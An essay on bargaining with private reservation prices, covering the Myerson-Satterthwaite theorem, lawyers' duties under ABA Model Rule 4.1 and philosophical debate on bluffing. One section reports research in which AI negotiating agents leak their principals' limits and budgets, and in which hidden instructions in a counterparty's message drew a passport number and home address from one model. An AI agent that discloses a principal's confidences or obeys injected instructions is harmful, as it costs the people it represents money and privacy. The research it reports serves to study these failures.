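People seem to bargain roughly like this with practice. In the experiments in *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), the bids and asks that people made over 50 rounds agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's formulas. Newcomers may bargain differently. Crawford's *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2015) models people who reason only a step or two ahead. Those who reason one step expect too much of the other side, name more aggressive prices and lose even more deals than the equilibrium predicts. Those who reason two steps are too pessimistic,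 ask for less and end up trading more than it predicts. Crawford also notes that the game has many equilibria. In one, both sides treat $7,000 as the only price worth naming, and the van sells.

Real hagglers can make a second offer when a bid of $6,167 falls short of an asking price of $6,500. That helps, but a side that expects a second round has less reason to be generous in the first. In the model of *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, the parties' private information comes out gradually, and it comes out faster when delay hurts them more. The van might still sell, but perhaps only after the buyer has paid to hire another for two weeks.

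### Why better rules don't fix it

If the sealed-price game wastes good deals, one might look for a better game. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no game can do everything one would want. They considered these conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the goods change hands whenever the buyer values them more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
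- *Incentive compatibility*: each side does best on average by reporting its true limit, provided that the other does so too.
- *Individual rationality*: nobody who knows their own limit expects to lose by taking part.
- *No subsidy*: all the money the seller gets comes from the buyer.

Suppose the two limits are independent and each could fall anywhere within some range. Suppose also that the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure in advance that a worthwhile deal exists, and that both sides care only about their average gain in money. Then no procedure meets all the conditions.

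The condition about honest reports also covers ordinary haggling, in which people don't report their limits, because of an argument known as the revelation principle. A confidential broker could ask both sides for their limits and then make the moves that each would have made in the haggling. Neither side would have a reason to lie, since the broker would then make moves suited to a false limit instead of the ones that side would have chosen for itself. The result would be the same as in the haggling. So if no honest procedure of this kind is efficient, no form of haggling is either.

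Getting honest limits out of both sides is possible but expensive. In one scheme, the buyer pays the seller's limit and the seller receives the buyer's limit. Neither can improve the price by misreporting, since each one's price depends only on what the other said. For the van, the buyer would pay $6,000 and the seller would receive $8,000, so somebody else would have to put in $2,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the smallest subsidy that would make the uniform example efficient, and at the scale used here it averages $1,667 per pair. That is as much as all the trades are worth, and it would recover about $260 per pair in lost gains.

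They also showed that the equilibrium in which the van fails to sell has the highest average gains that any voluntary procedure can reach in this example, so a different protocol could save some deals only by losing others. The neutral program described earlier, which takes both limits in confidence and returns the midpoint, can't do better either, because it is in effect Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. A buyer who enters his true limit of $8,000 is choosing the worst row of the table.

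The theorem covers only one buyer and one seller. Gresik and Satterthwaite explain why the problem fades in large markets, where no single trader can move the price and so nobody gains by misstating a limit. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that even two parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk. A fixed price also removes any reason to misstate a limit, since the parties can only take it or leave it. But the best fixed price in the uniform example is $5,000, and the van's seller wouldn't sell at that price. On average, the parties would realize 75% of the possible gains, less than by haggling.

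The theorem leaves open the possibility that two conscientious people could do better. If the buyer and the seller both told the truth because they thought they should, they could meet at $7,000 and never lose a worthwhile deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite rule out a set of voluntary rules that would make such honesty serve each side's interest. A moral duty to disclose would have to work against those interests, with no means of catching anyone who broke it. That is a fairly strong reason to accept secrecy, even though both sides lose some good deals because of it.

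### The principal's secret

When an agent does the bargaining, the principal decides whether to reveal the reservation price. A seller who is moving abroad on Friday is free to tell the buyer that she would take $6,000, but her agent may not tell him without her permission. Liu cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law governing agents, which requires an agent to keep the principal's confidences, be loyal and stay within the authority granted.

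AI agents have been poor at keeping a reservation price secret. In Liu's benchmark, 17 openly available models bargained over things like refunds, bills and second-hand sales, and they disclosed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. All but one stated the limit more often than they agreed to something worse than it. One agent seeking a credit from an internet provider asked for $165, threatened a formal complaint unless the two sides settled "at or above $145", and got $145. Direct requests usually aren't the cause, since tactics that fished for private information, including the limit, raised the rate of such disclosures by only about one percentage point.

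Liu measured how much an agent loses by disclosing its limit, using a scripted counterparty that offers exactly that limit once it hears it and then won't move. A simple rule-based agent that kept its limit secret won 70% of the gain available to it. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else, the agent won none. This is a worst case, because few real counterparties would respond so quickly and hold so firmly. The test also left out the largest commercial models, which may be less likely to disclose their limits.

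Buyers' agents have given away budgets too. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Each buyer's agent had a budget, which in some runs was 20% above the list price. Some of these agents paid more than the list price, so the researchers read a sample of the transcripts to find out why. Often the seller had asked for the budget early on, and the buyer's agent had revealed it. The seller then set its offers at that figure, and the buyer's agent accepted without objecting.

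Zhu and colleagues say they explicitly told the buyer agents not to reveal the budget. But the instruction they quote adds "unless necessary", which leaves a good deal to the agent's judgment when a seller asks directly. A longer version of the prompt in their appendix doesn't mention revealing the budget and only tells the agent to keep its thoughts and strategy to itself. They don't report how often agents revealed the budget. Their finding therefore shows that agents leak budgets under a loose instruction, but it is weaker evidence about a strict one. *MAGPIE* (2025) suggests that stricter instructions may not help much. Explicitly telling agents which facts were private lowered their leak rates by only 4.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

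A principal can avoid this problem by not telling the agent the reservation price. The van's seller could tell her agent to accept any offer over $7,200 and bring her every lower one. The agent would interrupt her more often and might still reveal the $7,200 threshold, but it couldn't reveal her $6,000 minimum.

### Using a limit that leaks

Suppose the buyer sends an AI agent to bargain for the sound van. The seller's agent asks what the budget is, the AI agent answers "$8,000", and the seller's agent holds out for $7,900 and gets it. The buyer's complaint is mainly against his own agent or the company that supplied it, which were supposed to keep his secret. The seller's agent told no lies and asked a plain question that anyone may decline to answer. If he had ignored the reply, he would have been giving away the seller's money.

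Tricking an agent into revealing the figure is different. Some scripted counterparties in Liu's benchmark hid instructions in their messages, and one model gave out its principal's passport number and home address in reply to a fake compliance check. A seller who gets a budget this way has done much the same thing as the agent who read the buyer's phone during the test drive.

Knowing the other side's limit doesn't guarantee a good price. In the grocery experiments, agents that knew it did worse than agents that had only a rough idea of it, because they conceded to the less informed side's ambitious offers. Training may remove this disadvantage. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to earn more as a seller that knew the buyer's limit, it raised prices sharply, in one version to an average above what the buyer could accept.

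The hardest case falls between asking plainly for the buyer's budget and using a trick to get it. Suppose the seller's agent asks because it knows that the model acting for the buyer reveals its budget to anyone who asks. Arguably, the buyer chose this agent and should bear the consequences, as he would if he had hired an indiscreet broker. But he may not know that it does this, and if it can also complete the purchase, he gets no chance to refuse the price. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that commented on the budget finding, expects that businesses, consumer authorities and courts will have to settle what "fair dealing" means between such agents.

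It also matters what the leaked number is. If it is the buyer's true limit of $8,000, the most he can lose is his gain from the deal, since at that price he is no worse off than without the van. But the number may be a budget, which is often only the amount he has made available. If he gave his agent $9,000 to spend on a van worth $8,000 to him, a seller who charges $9,000 leaves him $1,000 worse off than if he had not bought it. If the price on the windshield was $7,900, the seller also has good reason to think that the buyer's side has made a mistake. Taking the $9,000 then looks more like keeping an extra banknote that a customer handed over by accident than like successful bargaining.

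## What Model Rule 4.1 lets a negotiating lawyer say

When a buyer asks for the seller's limit, her agent can decline to answer, deflect the question or reply falsely. Before replying falsely, an agent who is an American lawyer has to consider Rule 4.1 of the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA), a national organization of lawyers, wrote as a model for the states.

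*Rules Of The Game*, in the ABA Journal, explains that most states base their own rules on the Model Rules, and that the state rules, not the Model Rules themselves, govern lawyers directly. An ABA ethics committee also publishes formal opinions interpreting the Model Rules. These opinions don't bind lawyers in Oregon but offer some guidance where the state has no authority of its own, according to *Ethical Negotiations* by Hierschbiel (2008), then deputy general counsel of the Oregon State Bar.

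### False statements and required disclosures

Rule 4.1(a) forbids a lawyer who is representing a client to "knowingly" tell a third person something false about a material fact or about the law. The buyer of the van is a third person, and so is his lawyer if he has one. For example, the seller's lawyer would make a false statement of law by telling the buyer that people in this state can never return a faulty vehicle, when they sometimes can.

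"Knowingly" requires actual knowledge, which the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* describes as a higher standard than negligence. If the seller tells her lawyer that the gearbox is fine, and he believes and repeats it, he hasn't broken the rule, even if a more careful lawyer would have checked.

A *material* fact is one that a reasonable person would give weight to in deciding whether to make the deal. Oregon's courts ask whether the falsehood would or could significantly influence the hearer's decision. Hierschbiel describes *In re Summer*, in which a client had been in two accidents but was hurt only in the first. His lawyer settled the first claim, then sent the medical records from that claim to the person responsible for the second accident to support another claim. That person found out and refused to pay. The court held that the lawyer's statements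 were still material, because a false statement can be material even if it fails to deceive.

Rule 4.1(b) requires a lawyer to disclose a material fact when disclosure is necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud, unless Rule 1.6, the duty of confidentiality, prohibits it. Suppose the seller has written to the buyer that the gearbox is new, and her lawyer learns while drawing up the bill of sale that it is failing. If he finishes the paperwork and says nothing, he helps her complete a fraud. He can urge her to correct the letter, and if she refuses he can usually stop acting for her. He has to tell the buyer himself only if nothing less will keep him from assisting the fraud and his state's confidentiality rule doesn't forbid it. Because he can often comply by withdrawing, the rule protects the buyer less than it seems to.

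### What the comments add

Under the ABA's official comment 1 to Rule 4.1, a lawyer must be truthful but generally has no duty to inform the other side of relevant facts. A paper from a University of Texas School of Law course for practicing lawyers takes this to mean that a lawyer needn't volunteer facts that hurt the client.

The same comment limits that freedom. A lawyer can't repeat someone else's statement if he knows it is false, so he can't say "the seller tells me there are no faults" when he knows there are some. In the version in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules*, misrepresentation also includes "partially true but misleading statements" and omissions that amount to false statements. In the case *In re Eadie*, an Oregon lawyer persuaded the other party to settle with his client without revealing that he intended to seek costs afterwards. The court found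 that he had intentionally withheld a material fact.

The exception that matters most to negotiators is in Comment 2, which covers types of statements that, under generally accepted conventions in negotiation, "ordinarily are not taken as statements of material fact". These include estimates of price or value, a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, and the existence of an undisclosed principal, except where hiding the principal would be fraud. A lawyer who bought fields for Disney could therefore ordinarily leave Disney's name out of the talks.

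The wording has changed slightly. *Will your Gotcha Getcha?* (Farber and McGuinness, 2010), a handout for labor negotiators, still quotes the older version, in which price estimates and settlement intentions "are in this category". In the version on the Washington Courts website, they "are ordinarily in this category". The ABA added this second "ordinarily" in 2002, in a general revision of the Model Rules. It evidently did so to keep lawyers from reading the sentence as a blanket exemption, so a false estimate or a false account of a client's intentions can break the rule in unusual circumstances.

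States have also made their own changes. The Eastern District of New York's training materials, *Ethics for Mediation Advocates* (2018), report that Georgia added a sentence stating that "puffing" doesn't violate the rule. The Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Ethics Question of the Month July 2020* (2020) shows that the Texas comment excludes price estimates because listeners regard them as opinion or conjecture, and deals with negotiating conventions separately. The Texas wording is a little clearer about the reasons. A van's value is partly a matter of opinion, but the price its seller has decided to accept is a fact. If a lawyer may misstate that price at all, it is because of how people negotiate.

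### The two ethics opinions

The ABA's committee has considered false statements about a client's limit in two opinions, each concerning a different listener. Formal Opinion 93-370 (1993) concerns judges who take part in pretrial settlement talks. According to a summary by the lawyer Spahn (2000), the committee concluded that a lawyer may not reveal the limits of his settlement authority to the judge without the client's consent, and that the judge may not require him to. If the judge asks anyway, the lawyer may not lie. The committee added that "a certain amount of posturing or puffery" may be acceptable between opposing lawyers.

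Formal Opinion 06-439 (April 2006) covers lawyers who negotiate with each other or through a mediator, including a mediator who goes back and forth between parties in separate rooms. The committee found that Rule 4.1 applies the same way in all these settings. The stricter rule on candor toward courts doesn't apply, because a private mediator isn't a court. The committee gave examples of statements that Rule 4.1 allows and statements it prohibits, which Spahn also summarizes.

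A party may insist that it won't settle for less than $200 when it would in fact take $150, and may overstate its confidence that it can find other suppliers. The committee called such remarks posturing or puffing, and held that parties to a negotiation wouldn't ordinarily be expected to rely on them. But an employer's lawyer can't tell a union that a benefit will cost $100 per employee when he knows that it will cost $20. A lawyer can't promise to produce nonexistent documents at trial, and neither a prosecutor nor a defense lawyer can invent an eyewitness.

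If a company's board has authorized its lawyer to pay more than $50, the lawyer may still say that the company doesn't wish to settle for more than $50, because that statement is about what the company wants. He may not say that the board has formally disapproved any higher figure, because that would report a board decision that never happened. Both statements are false, and both would encourage the other side to accept $50.

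The committee took its test from the American Law Institute's summary of the law governing lawyers. The test is whether the listener would reasonably regard the statement as one of fact or merely as an expression of the speaker's state of mind. People who bargain often hear "we won't go above $50" and discount it, but few would expect a lawyer to make up a vote.

The committee also considered Rule 8.4(c), which forbids lawyers to engage in dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation and doesn't mention materiality. Read literally, it would prohibit every bluff. According to Farber and McGuinness, the committee rejected this reading because it would leave Rule 4.1 with no effect, and concluded that 8.4(c) doesn't prohibit what 4.1(a) permits.

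The parties also cannot agree to waive the rule's protection, according to Ezel's *ABA Formal Opinion 06-439*, a legal publisher's summary. The committee was addressing the argument that people who enter mediation accept some deception. People can usually waive their own claims, so this refusal suggests that the committee saw Rule 4.1 as protecting more than the parties themselves, perhaps including public confidence in lawyers.

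### Whether a lawyer may lie about the bottom line

Commentators disagree about whether these opinions allow a lawyer to misstate a client's reservation price. *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)*, a post on the law professors' blog Indisputably, disputes the legal scholar Charles Craver's claim that comment 2 plainly excludes settlement intentions from material facts. The post stresses the comment's word "ordinarily" and argues that in both opinions the committee treated a client's actual bottom line as material. On that reading, lawyers should be able to rely on what the other side tells them about its bottom line.

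Dolak takes the opposite view in *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, concluding that a lawyer may ordinarily misstate the client's limit in private negotiations. Dolak lists several justifications that people have offered. One is that such a statement concerns the client's intentions and so isn't a statement of fact. Another is that the limit is never fixed, because the client chose it partly by guessing what the other side would pay. Others are that a ban would be unworkable and that, because such lies are very hard to detect, it would put the lawyers who obeyed it at a disadvantage.

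The first two justifications are weak. An intention is a fact about someone, even if strangers can't check it. Some clients do set their limit by guessing at the other side's, but the van's seller would take $6,000 because of what the van is worth to her, whatever the buyer might be willing to pay. The two practical justifications are better, but they are reasons not to forbid the lie, and don't show that the statement is true or harmless.

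Dolak's reading is the better account of what the committee decided. The 1993 opinion is about answering a judge, and in it the committee allowed for puffery between opposing lawyers. The 2006 opinion's example of a party who insists on $200 but would take $150 would make no sense if every false statement of a bottom line broke the rule. The State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion Interim No. 12-0007* (2014), a draft by the bar's committee on professional responsibility, takes a similar position. Its digest calls false statements of material fact improper but allows some puffing about a party's negotiating goals or willingness to compromise.

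The post on Indisputably makes a stronger case about a lawyer's authority. A client who tells her lawyer "you can go down to $6,000" has given an instruction at a particular time, and a lawyer who denies receiving it resembles the one who invents a board vote. Pollack, who writes about mediation, describes a defense lawyer who has authority to pay $750,000 and has offered $650,000. The other side asks, "Are you authorized to settle for $750,000?" If the lawyer says no, he has answered a factual question falsely. Hierschbiel thinks that knowingly misstating one's authority to a mediator would probably break the rule, and she recommends declining to answer. She also mentions lawyers who ask the client for a settlement range, or for no specific authority, so that they have no exact figure to protect.

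A layman may find it odd that Rule 4.1 treats "she won't take less than $7,300" differently from "she hasn't authorized me to take less than $7,300," since both may cost the buyer the same amount. The distinction makes sense only if lawyers hear the two sentences differently, and a buyer without a lawyer may not hear a difference.

### Statements about the van

Suppose the van's seller has hired a lawyer to sell it and authorized him to accept $6,000. The lawyer knows the gearbox is failing. The table applies the rule, its comments and the 2006 opinion to things he might tell the buyer. A state's own wording of the rule and the circumstances could change some of the answers.

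| The lawyer's statement | Likely result under Rule 4.1 |
|---|---|
| "We're asking $7,900." | Allowed, because it is an offer |
| "She won't take less than $7,300." | Ordinarily allowed, as a statement of settlement intentions |
| "I'm not authorized to go below $7,300." | Probably forbidden, as a false report of an instruction |
| "In my view it's worth $8,500." | Ordinarily allowed, as an estimate of value |
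| "A dealer valued it at $8,500 last week," when no dealer did | Forbidden |
| "I'm sure I can find another buyer," when he has doubts | Ordinarily allowed, as exaggerated confidence |
| "Someone offered $7,300 this morning," when nobody did | Forbidden |
| "It had new brakes in May," which is true, when the buyer asks about mechanical faults | Possibly forbidden, as a misleading half-truth |
| Nothing at all about the gearbox | Ordinarily allowed, unless his silence assists a fraud by the seller |

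In an earlier example, an invented offer cost the buyer $400. Dolak regards a similar tactic, exaggerating a competing bid while licensing out a client's rights, as a plain breach of Rule 4.1, because the existence and size of another offer are facts. The ABA Journal's account of the 2006 opinion opens with the owner of an old car who claims to have a higher offer already, and notes that people expect such embellishment in horse trading. People may excuse it in a private seller, but a lawyer who made the same claim for her would risk his license.

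Stinson, a law firm that answers readers' questions on legal ethics, considers a lawyer who wants to tell the owner of a private company that its shares are worth only $10, though his own expert has valued them at $15. Comment 2 ordinarily covers estimates of that kind, but it wouldn't cover a claim that the expert had valued them at $10, for the same reason that the van lawyer can't make up a dealer's valuation.

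As the last row shows, the lawyer can keep his license after letting a buyer pay $7,400 for a van worth $6,500, as long as he has told no lies or half-truths and the seller's own silence isn't fraudulent. Whether that silence is fraudulent depends on the general law of sales, which can be stricter, so complying with Rule 4.1 doesn't guarantee that the sale will stand.

Rule 4.1 covers only lawyers, and only while they are representing a client. It doesn't apply to an estate agent, a car broker, or a seller who does her own haggling. It doesn't bind an AI agent either, although a lawyer who uses one to negotiate raises further questions about his own duties. A lawyer acting as a mediator also falls outside the rule, because a mediator has no client. But McGuireWoods summarizes an ABA opinion on lawyers who mediate as giving them less leeway for untrue statements than the lawyers on either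 side have. The American Arbitration Association's *ABA Formal Opinion 518* reports that the ABA's committee issued the opinion in October 2025.

### Discipline

Most of the disciplinary cases concern facts that bargaining conventions don't cover. Hierschbiel cites decisions from Kentucky, Louisiana and Ohio that disciplined lawyers for failing to disclose that a client had died before the parties settled. The ABA's committee had also concluded in a 1995 opinion that a lawyer for an injured person must tell the court and the opposing lawyer if the client dies.

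A client's death affects what an injury claim is worth, since there will be no future medical bills. Hierschbiel's more basic reason for disclosing it is that an agent needs a principal, so a lawyer loses his authority to act for a client who dies. She thinks he must disclose the death even if the parties have already announced a settlement in court and only the paperwork remains, because he can't sign anything for a client who no longer exists.

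A Nebraska lawyer's client owed money to a hospital, which had a lien, meaning a right to be paid out of any compensation the client received. The lawyer learned that the hospital wrongly believed the available insurance was limited to $150,000. He kept negotiating a release of the lien that rested expressly on that mistake, according to Product Liability Law & Strategy's *Negotiating the Ethics of Settling a Product Liability Suit* (2011). The hospital later discovered another policy and argued that the release didn't bind it. The court suspended the lawyer for six months. His main fault was letting the hospital sign based on an error he knew about, and comment 1's rule that lawyers have no general duty to inform the other side didn't protect him.

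Lawyers rarely face discipline for how they negotiate. Farber and McGuinness report that a review of seven years of disciplinary actions under Rule 4.1 found none for conduct in negotiations. That count seems either too low or too narrow, because Stinson cites a 2008 Colorado case, *In re Rosen*, about a concealed death. Still, it is plausible that discipline is rare, because most negotiations take place in private and a disciplinary committee has little evidence afterwards besides two conflicting accounts of what people said.

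### What lawyers say they would do

The best-known evidence on whether lawyers follow the rule is a survey reported in Hinshaw and Alberts (2011), *Doing the Right Thing*, which gave a hypothetical case to 734 lawyers from the areas around Phoenix, Arizona, and St. Louis, Missouri. In the case, a client asks the lawyer to go along with a fraudulent settlement, which would mean deceiving the other side about a material fact. About 30% were willing. Another 20% weren't sure, according to *Hinshaw paper explores negotiation ethics* in ASU News, which is published by the university where both researchers worked. That leaves about half who would have refused.

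Pollack reports milder figures from the same research, in which 62% would have acted ethically, 19% would not and 19% weren't sure. The two sets may describe different questions. ASU News' *Law study looks at gender differences in negotiation ethics* says the survey followed the first request with a subtler one. Men and women answered the first alike but differed on the second. In both sets of figures, at least a third of the lawyers did not clearly refuse to take part in a fraud.

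Respondents risk nothing by answering a hypothetical case, and lawyers from two cities may not represent the rest of the country. The result could be too high or too low, because some lawyers might refuse on a questionnaire but give in to a real client with a large fee, while others might think harder with a real license at stake. Todd, in a column for the District of Columbia Bar, connects the result to confusion about what counts as a "material fact". If that is the main cause, better teaching might help, and the rule may be partly to blame, because it requires lawyers to know that a false statement about a client's limit is ordinarily immaterial while one about the lawyer's authority probably isn't.

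Farber and McGuinness report that, of 100 lawyers polled at the ABA's 1997 annual meeting, 61 thought it ethically permissible to engage in "settlement puffery" that involved misrepresentation, and 73 admitted to puffery in their own negotiations. If "puffery" meant the same thing in both questions, at least 12 of the lawyers had done something they didn't consider permissible.

### White's defense of a modest rule

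In January 1980, a commission published a draft of the ABA's Model Rules with a much stricter rule on negotiation. That rule, then numbered 4.2, would in some cases have required lawyers to correct the other side's mistakes. James J. White, a law professor at the University of Michigan, responded with *Machiavelli and the Bar* (1980), an article that scholars credit with influencing the final text. White welcomed the idea of separate rules for negotiation but argued that they should require less than complete truthfulness.

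His central claim is that misleading an opponent about one's true settling point is "the essence of negotiation". A lawyer who couldn't do it would serve clients badly. Unions, for example, commonly hide two or three serious demands among twenty-five or more that they are prepared to drop, and each of the extra demands misrepresents what the members want.

White also thought that what counts as truthful depends on the listener. When he asked students in his negotiation seminar about a lawyer who distorts the value of a piece of property, they routinely found it acceptable, if not always wise, against another lawyer, but inappropriate against an aged and ignorant owner. A single standard for all negotiations would be too strict for the first case or too lax for the second. Comment 2 leaves room for this difference because it makes whether a statement is one of fact depend on the circumstances.

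White argued on practical grounds that because lawyers negotiate in private, a disciplinary body would seldom learn of a lie about a limit, and a rule that many lawyers broke without consequence would disadvantage only those who kept it. But he didn't think lawyers could do whatever they liked in a negotiation. He believed that a lawyer who has relied on a court decision in the talks must tell the other side if a higher court then overrules it.

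The case for a stricter rule starts from the lawyer's professional role. White quotes a federal judge, Alvin Rubin, who wrote that someone dealing with a lawyer shouldn't need the caution of a person buying supposedly antique copper jugs in a bazaar. Rubin thought a professional ethic binds the conscience and isn't just a rule of the game that people follow because other players do. Charles Fried, a legal scholar whom Farber and McGuinness cite on this side, held that a lie in negotiation offends against the integrity of both the person deceived and the lawyer who tells it. *Deceptive Negotiating*, an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, adds a practical reason, which is that clients may hire lawyers partly because other people find lawyers trustworthy. The article doesn't claim that trust always matters. In a house sale, for example, the buyer has the title searched whoever the seller is.

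A stricter rule could impose a broad duty to be fair and candid, or only ban false statements about a client's limit and authority. White's arguments are stronger against the broad duty, because nobody could say exactly what it required, and a lawyer might have to give up part of the client's surplus to satisfy it. The narrow ban would be easy to understand, and a lawyer could always comply by stating an offer and declining to discuss the limit. The lawyer could still open at $7,900 and concede slowly.

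The narrow ban would also hurt honest lawyers less than its opponents fear, if comment 2 is right that negotiators don't take such statements as facts. A bluff that nobody believes gains very little, so lawyers should lose little by giving it up. If bluffs do win money, some listeners must be relying on them, and the convention isn't as widely understood as the comment assumes. A defender of the present rule could answer that an experienced opponent treats "she won't take less than $7,300" as a sign of how firmly the seller will hold out, without believing the figure. That is probably true of two lawyers who negotiate every week, and much less true of a man buying a van.

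Enforcement is still the hardest problem for any ban. The figure the seller gave her lawyer is confidential, so the buyer would almost never be able to prove that the lawyer lied about it. Robert Mnookin, a scholar of negotiation, worries that each side would use the rule to gain leverage by threatening the other with ethics charges. In *Was Machiavelli Right?*, Reilly (2008) expects attempts to strengthen the duty of candor to fail, and offers techniques negotiators can use to protect themselves from liars. This is good advice for people who negotiate often, but the van's buyer does not.

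*Honesty Among Lawyers*, a later survey, found that lawyers who more strongly saw negotiation as a game with artificial rules were less honest in situations where the professional rules didn't require disclosure. Lawyers with higher scores for moral character were less inclined to see it that way. The survey shows a correlation, so it can't establish that talk of games and conventions makes lawyers less honest, which is roughly what Rubin feared.

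## Whether lying about a reservation price wrongs the other side

Under Rule 4.1 a lawyer can ordinarily overstate a client's limit without risking his license, but the overstatement may still wrong the person who hears it. Suppose the owner of the sound van does her own bargaining. She would take $6,000, but she tells the buyer, "I can't go below $7,400." He believes her and pays $7,400. People sometimes say this only to turn down a lower offer, but she wants him to take it as a statement of her limit, and that statement is false.

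She hasn't misled him about the van itself, and he still gains $600. Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, imagine a homeowner who claims to be in no hurry to sell, although she has to move a thousand miles away for a job. If she instead said the house was in excellent condition when she knew it had a serious plumbing fault, that lie might cost the buyer just as much. But few people would condemn her for pretending she was in no hurry, and some would call it shrewd.

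A small British survey that Sherwood cites found similar leniency. Consumers rated six kinds of lie, and they considered only lying about one's age to get a pint of beer less wrong than lying about one's finances while negotiating for a new car.

Dees and Cramton find this puzzling. The buyer of the house would bargain differently if he knew how pressed the owner was to sell, and he has no good way of finding out. In other matters, courts treat a fact as material or make a party disclose it for these reasons.

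### Rules of the game

The best-known defense is Albert Carr's 1968 Harvard Business Review article, "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" Carr thought that business was impersonal, like a game, and had its own ethics. "No one expects poker to be played on the ethical principles preached in churches," he wrote, as quoted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, a page of extracts. He thought it proper for a poker player to bluff a friend out of the rewards of a good hand. On this view the van's seller has simply played well. According to *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, an outline of the article, Carr also claimed that business people who won't bluff put themselves at a serious disadvantage. That would explain why people bluff, but it doesn't show that the buyer has no complaint.

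Dees and Cramton answer that calling something a game doesn't justify it. If two people invented a game of throwing knives at pedestrians from a tenth-floor window, following its rules wouldn't excuse them. Poker is acceptable because it harms no outsiders, the players know the rules and can leave, the stakes are usually modest, and the players are more or less evenly matched. Haggling over a souvenir often meets these conditions, but buying a house or settling an accident claim mostly doesn't.

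Carr's defenders usually say that negotiators consent to such lies. Sherwood replies that if the seller and the buyer had really agreed that she may lie about her limit, she should lose nothing by reminding him. But if she said "I can't go below $7,400, though that may not be true," he would have little reason to raise his offer. She leaves out the reminder because she hopes he will believe her, at least a little.

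The philosopher Alan Strudler defends bluffing about limits but thinks that Sherwood's argument goes too far. In *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, Strudler (2023) accepts that people can consent to being lied to, as players do when they join Liar, Liar, a parlor game in which they score by deceiving each other about their own lives. The lies can still succeed because nobody knows which stories are false. But Strudler doubts that negotiators have given this consent. Someone desperate for a ride may accept one from a friend who sometimes drives drunk, and he can still complain if the friend turns out to be drunk and crashes. Likewise, a customer may go to a car dealer because he needs a car, even though he hates the lies that come with buying one.

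### Whether the bluff is a lie

Another defense is that the seller's statement isn't a lie. In 1982 the philosopher Thomas Carson and two colleagues accepted that bluffing is lying, though typically permissible. Carson changed his mind in *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), which considers an owner who tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest price he will accept for his house, when he would take $80,000. Carson grants that this is a lie by standard definitions, which require a deliberate false statement and an intent to deceive, but argues that such bluffs typically aren't lies.

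Carson's reason comes from a different definition of lying. *Lying and Deception*, a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that a liar says something he believes to be false, or probably false, in a context where he *warrants* its truth, meaning that he promises or guarantees it. One of Carson's cases is a witness who gives false testimony to save his own life and doesn't care whether anyone believes it. The witness has lied because he vouched for his testimony, even though he didn't intend to deceive anybody. Carson thinks both sides in a negotiation usually give up the ordinary warranty of truth about their positions.

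Under this definition, the question about the van is whether the seller guarantees that his stated limit is true. "I can't go below $7,400" may carry no guarantee between two dealers who haggle every week, but it probably does when said to a teenager buying his first vehicle. In *The Morality of Bluffing*, Carson (2005) rejected the philosopher Fritz Allhoff's claim that everyone who negotiates endorses the practice of misstating limits. His reply included the example, mentioned earlier, of the naive adolescent buying a used car.

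Even where the definition applies, the seller may still have wronged the buyer, because she wants him to believe something false and to pay more as a result. Carson seems to accept that this needs a justification, since he also proposed a principle of self-defense. It permits a negotiator to lie about his position, or to deceive the other side about it, when the other side is clearly doing the same and is likely to harm him by it. Otherwise, he should by default do neither. Sherwood objects that the two requirements are rarely both met. If the buyer says he can't pay more than $6,500 and the seller knows this is false, she can ignore it and has nothing to defend herself against. Carson replied that even a failed lie can unsettle someone into revealing her own position, but he conceded that his principle seldom justifies lying.

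Gerald Wetlaufer, a law professor, took the opposite view from the start. In *The Ethics of Lying in Negotiations* (1990), he held that false statements about limits are lies and that the usual excuses for them fail. He was writing about lawyers, and an essay published by the American Inns of Court (2016) reports his conclusion that they must make room for a broader ethics than the Model Rules. In one respect, his position fits the van case better than Carson's, because the seller would have no reason to say her sentence if it guaranteed nothing and everyone knew it.

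### What a false figure tells the buyer

Strudler argues that a false figure can convey true information. In a 1995 article, he described moving about ten boxes from a Madrid hotel to an apartment. A taxi had carried them before, but this driver pretended to be shocked and declared that there were far too many. When Strudler offered to pay extra, the driver kept shaking his head, so Strudler gave up and rented a car. The driver left cursing him for refusing to bargain. Strudler realized only then that "too many boxes" had meant "this will cost you a lot."

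He thinks bargaining needs such statements because each side has to learn whether a deal is possible, but whoever reveals a limit first risks losing most of the surplus. Exaggerated claims let both sides approach the truth in stages. If the van's seller says she can't go below $7,400, the buyer at least learns that an offer of $4,000 would waste everyone's time.

Dees and Cramton (1995), in *Deception and Mutual Trust*, reply that Strudler conflates two cases. If both sides can decode the claim, it doesn't mislead, and Dees and Cramton wouldn't call it deception. If the speaker does mean to mislead, it is hard to see how that helps the two sides reach a deal. Decoding is also difficult, as it is with inflated letters of recommendation. The taxi story supports them, since the customer didn't decode the lie and the driver lost the fare. The driver could have told Strudler the same thing by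 saying "Ten boxes will cost you a lot extra." Strudler grants that there may have been other ways to say it but sees nothing wrongful in the way the driver chose.

By 2023 Strudler had added a second argument, which replaces consent with *assumption of risk*. He holds that a person assumes a risk when he knowingly and voluntarily exposes himself to it and it is fair to impose it on him. In his example, Paolo announces before a poker game that he doesn't consent to any bluffing, the others laugh, and he joins anyway. Paolo hasn't consented to bluffing, but he has knowingly exposed himself to it, and it would be unfair to make the others change the game for him. The argument doesn't cover naive negotiators, who don't know the risk, or lies about material aspects of the deal, which would leave a buyer unable to tell what he was buying.

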